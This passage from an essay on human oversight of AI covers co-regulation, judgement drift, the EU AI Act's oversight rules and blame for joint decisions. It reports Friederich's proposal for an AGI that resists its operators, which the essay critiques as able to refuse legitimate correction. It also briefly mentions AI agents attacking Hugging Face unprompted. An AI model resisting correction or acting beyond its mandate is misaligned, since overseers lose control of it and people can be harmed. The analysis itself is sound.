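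These measures seem useful, but many are ordinary external controls. Someone outside the pair has to require the software to show its sources and check that it does. The division of labour also fits awkwardly with the paper's glossary, which defines co-regulation as a process whose outcome neither party fully controls. The two may be compatible if the person chooses the question and both influence the answer. But someone who wants people to have the final say will want to know what happens when the two conflict.

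Gutoreva and colleagues cite neurofeedback as evidence that co-regulation already exists. In neurofeedback, a device measures a patient's brain activity and shows it to him so that he can learn to change it. The patient and the device influence each other, but a clinician can choose the target and test whether the patient has improved, so this example also has an overseer outside the pair. The paper acknowledges that nobody has directly validated its framework.

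### When the person's own judgement has shifted

Suppose the governor has used her editor for a year, and it favours vivid stories over figures. She has come to find figures dull and accepts more of the stories, so the editor offers still more. She and the editor are adjusting to each other exactly as co-regulation requires, but even when they agree on how much to rely on stories, both may be wrong.

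To detect the change, someone needs a standard that neither she nor the editor has altered. She could reread letters she wrote before she had the editor, or write one each month without the editor. A colleague who doesn't use the editor could judge whether her recent letters contain enough evidence. A bank could occasionally hide the program's recommendations and have its officers decide alone.

None of these checks alone shows that her judgement has got worse. She may have learned that parents understand a story about one child's bus journey better than a table of distances. The colleague can tell her that her standards have changed and ask why. If she can give reasons he can check, such as the questions parents asked after each kind of letter, she may have improved. If she can only say that figures now feel wrong, he has more cause for concern.

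The colleague may not be independent either. If every member of the council uses the same company's editor, their agreement is weaker evidence that the letter is sound. The council could ask one member to read letters without AI, or use a model from another company. Another company's model would help less if both models were trained on similar text and made similar mistakes.

Mutual regulation can therefore help the governor notice mistakes as she works, but the pair still needs an outsider to check their work. The outsider only has to be likely to make different mistakes from theirs, even if his judgement is no better in general.

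### Symbiosis instead of obedience

The philosopher Simon Friederich uses "symbiosis" for a relation between AI and a whole society. He focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he expects to play a major role in determining who has power. Alignment researchers commonly aim for AGI that tries to do what its operators want. Friederich argues that if the researchers succeed, the operators will gain enormous power, and that sooner or later someone will use that power to wage war or establish a lasting dictatorship.

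He borrows a distinction from Bostrom between transition risks and state risks. The danger that AGI will pursue harmful goals of its own is mainly a transition risk, since it largely disappears if people learn to prevent it. The danger that someone will misuse an obedient AGI is a state risk, which lasts as long as the AGI does. If the chance of catastrophic misuse were 1 per cent a year, for example, it would be about 40 per cent over 50 years and 63 per cent over a century.

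Friederich thinks laws about who may use the AGI would not be enough, because other people would have to enforce them against someone with an AGI on her side. An AGI that obeyed a political leader would be like an army that put the leader's wishes above the constitution. He therefore suggests that democracies should tentatively aim for AGI that serves human welfare and respects human rights, but isn't tied to any particular person's wishes. Such an AGI would resist anyone who tried to take it over.

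He compares this AGI to a university, whose norms help researchers resist political pressure, and to a constitutional court. Private companies might own it under public supervision, as some own power stations. The AGI might have its own preferences, perhaps about how people organise their markets, and people would freely accommodate some of them in return for its help.

This proposal could prevent a dictator from using AGI, but it creates a problem for oversight. An AGI that can refuse a dictator can also refuse an elected government trying to correct a fault in the AGI. It would need to distinguish a takeover from a legitimate repair, and it might get this wrong precisely when it is faulty. A constitutional court can resist a president too, but judges retire, other people have to carry out their rulings, and legislators can amend the constitution.

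Friederich recognises part of the danger. He writes that trying to build such an AGI quickly would be very risky if harmful goals turn out to be a greater threat than misuse. He also suggests that a system would have less reason to hide its preferences if its developers did not demand complete obedience. That may be partly true, but the system would still have a reason to hide any preference its developers would not tolerate.

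A more limited design might avoid some of these problems. An AGI could obey its operators unless they ordered it to break the law, and courts and several independent officials, acting together, could have the power to shut it down. No single person could then use it to seize power. The officials would have to remain independent of one another, though, and an aspiring dictator would probably try to replace them first.

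### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), these include systems used in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The Act would probably cover the bank's program but not the governor's editor.

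The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording of the main rule. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
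- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The Act also gives duties to deployers, the organisations that use these systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give those overseers the necessary support. Enough time could count as support, but neither article sets a minimum amount of time.

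Article 14 covers inspection and the power to stop fairly directly. It is weaker on independent judgement, because it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. A loan officer can know about the bias and still accept 70 of 100 wrong recommendations. The article also depends on the system having an output that someone can override. If an official drafts the reasons for a decision with a text editor that completes her sentences, there may be no separate output for her to override.

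Regulators will have to decide how to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* considers methods from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how effective overseers are. A checklist could confirm that an overseer has an override button and has attended a course, while an experiment could measure how many deliberately inserted mistakes she catches.

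Counting overrides would not be enough to tell whether the officer overrides the right recommendations. Suppose the bank's program makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, and the officer overrides 100 recommendations. If she chose them at random, she would catch only about ten mistakes and overturn about 90 correct recommendations. The bank would end up with about 180 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if she had overridden none. Gutoreva and colleagues cite a framework that separates relying on AI too often or too seldom from relying on it in the wrong cases.

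The Act comes closest to requiring independence in its rule on remote biometric identification, which includes recognising people from a distance by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person catches 80 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, four in 100 get through. If the system has influenced both people and each catches 30 per cent, 49 in 100 get through, or up to 70 if they miss the same ones. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers this requirement disproportionate, although a false match can do great harm there.

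None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. Those for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before that date. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities.

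### Who answers for a joint decision?

Suppose the loan officer follows the program's wrong advice and refuses a sound application. The program can't apologise, pay compensation or be fired, so people have to answer for the decision. But the person who should correct the mistake may not be the one to blame for it.

The bank should put the mistake right, because it refused the loan and chose to use the program. The officer deserves blame if she had time to read the application and ignored an obvious error. If the bank expected her to handle 200 applications in an eight-hour day, she had less than two and a half minutes for each, and whoever set that target is more at fault. The program's maker may also be at fault if it knew about the error and sold the program anyway. Several parties can be seriously at fault at once, so the officer's carelessness wouldn't make the maker's concealment any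 less serious.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Oversight rules can put employees in this position by requiring their signatures without giving them the time and authority to refuse. Article 26 provides some protection by making the deployer responsible for choosing overseers with the necessary authority and for supporting them.

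It is harder to trace how a mistake came about when the AI is an integrated partner. If the governor's editor suggests a false claim about the buses and she sends it to parents, she is still responsible for it, because she could have checked the timetable and parents were relying on her. If the editor gives thousands of writers the same false information, its maker may also be responsible, even though each writer chose to include it.

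It is less clear how much to blame her if a year with the editor has made her worse at recognising a weak argument. She would have a good excuse if the company had deliberately changed her standards without her knowledge. But if she knew the editor could have this effect and took no precautions, she would be more like a driver who sets off tired. He may not be able to react in time when a child runs into the road, but he could have decided not to drive.

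A delegated agent makes it easier to separate what the person asked for from what the system did, but not having ordered a harmful step doesn't excuse the user. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, and the company still had to answer for the result because it had set them running and was responsible for containing them.

People affected by a decision also need to know that AI was involved. Article 26 will require deployers to tell people when a system covered by Annex III makes or helps make a decision about them. Deployers will also have to keep any of the system's automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Once told, the rejected applicant could ask the bank for its reasons. If the officer can only repeat the program's recommendation, the bank should have someone else decide the application again without seeing that recommendation.
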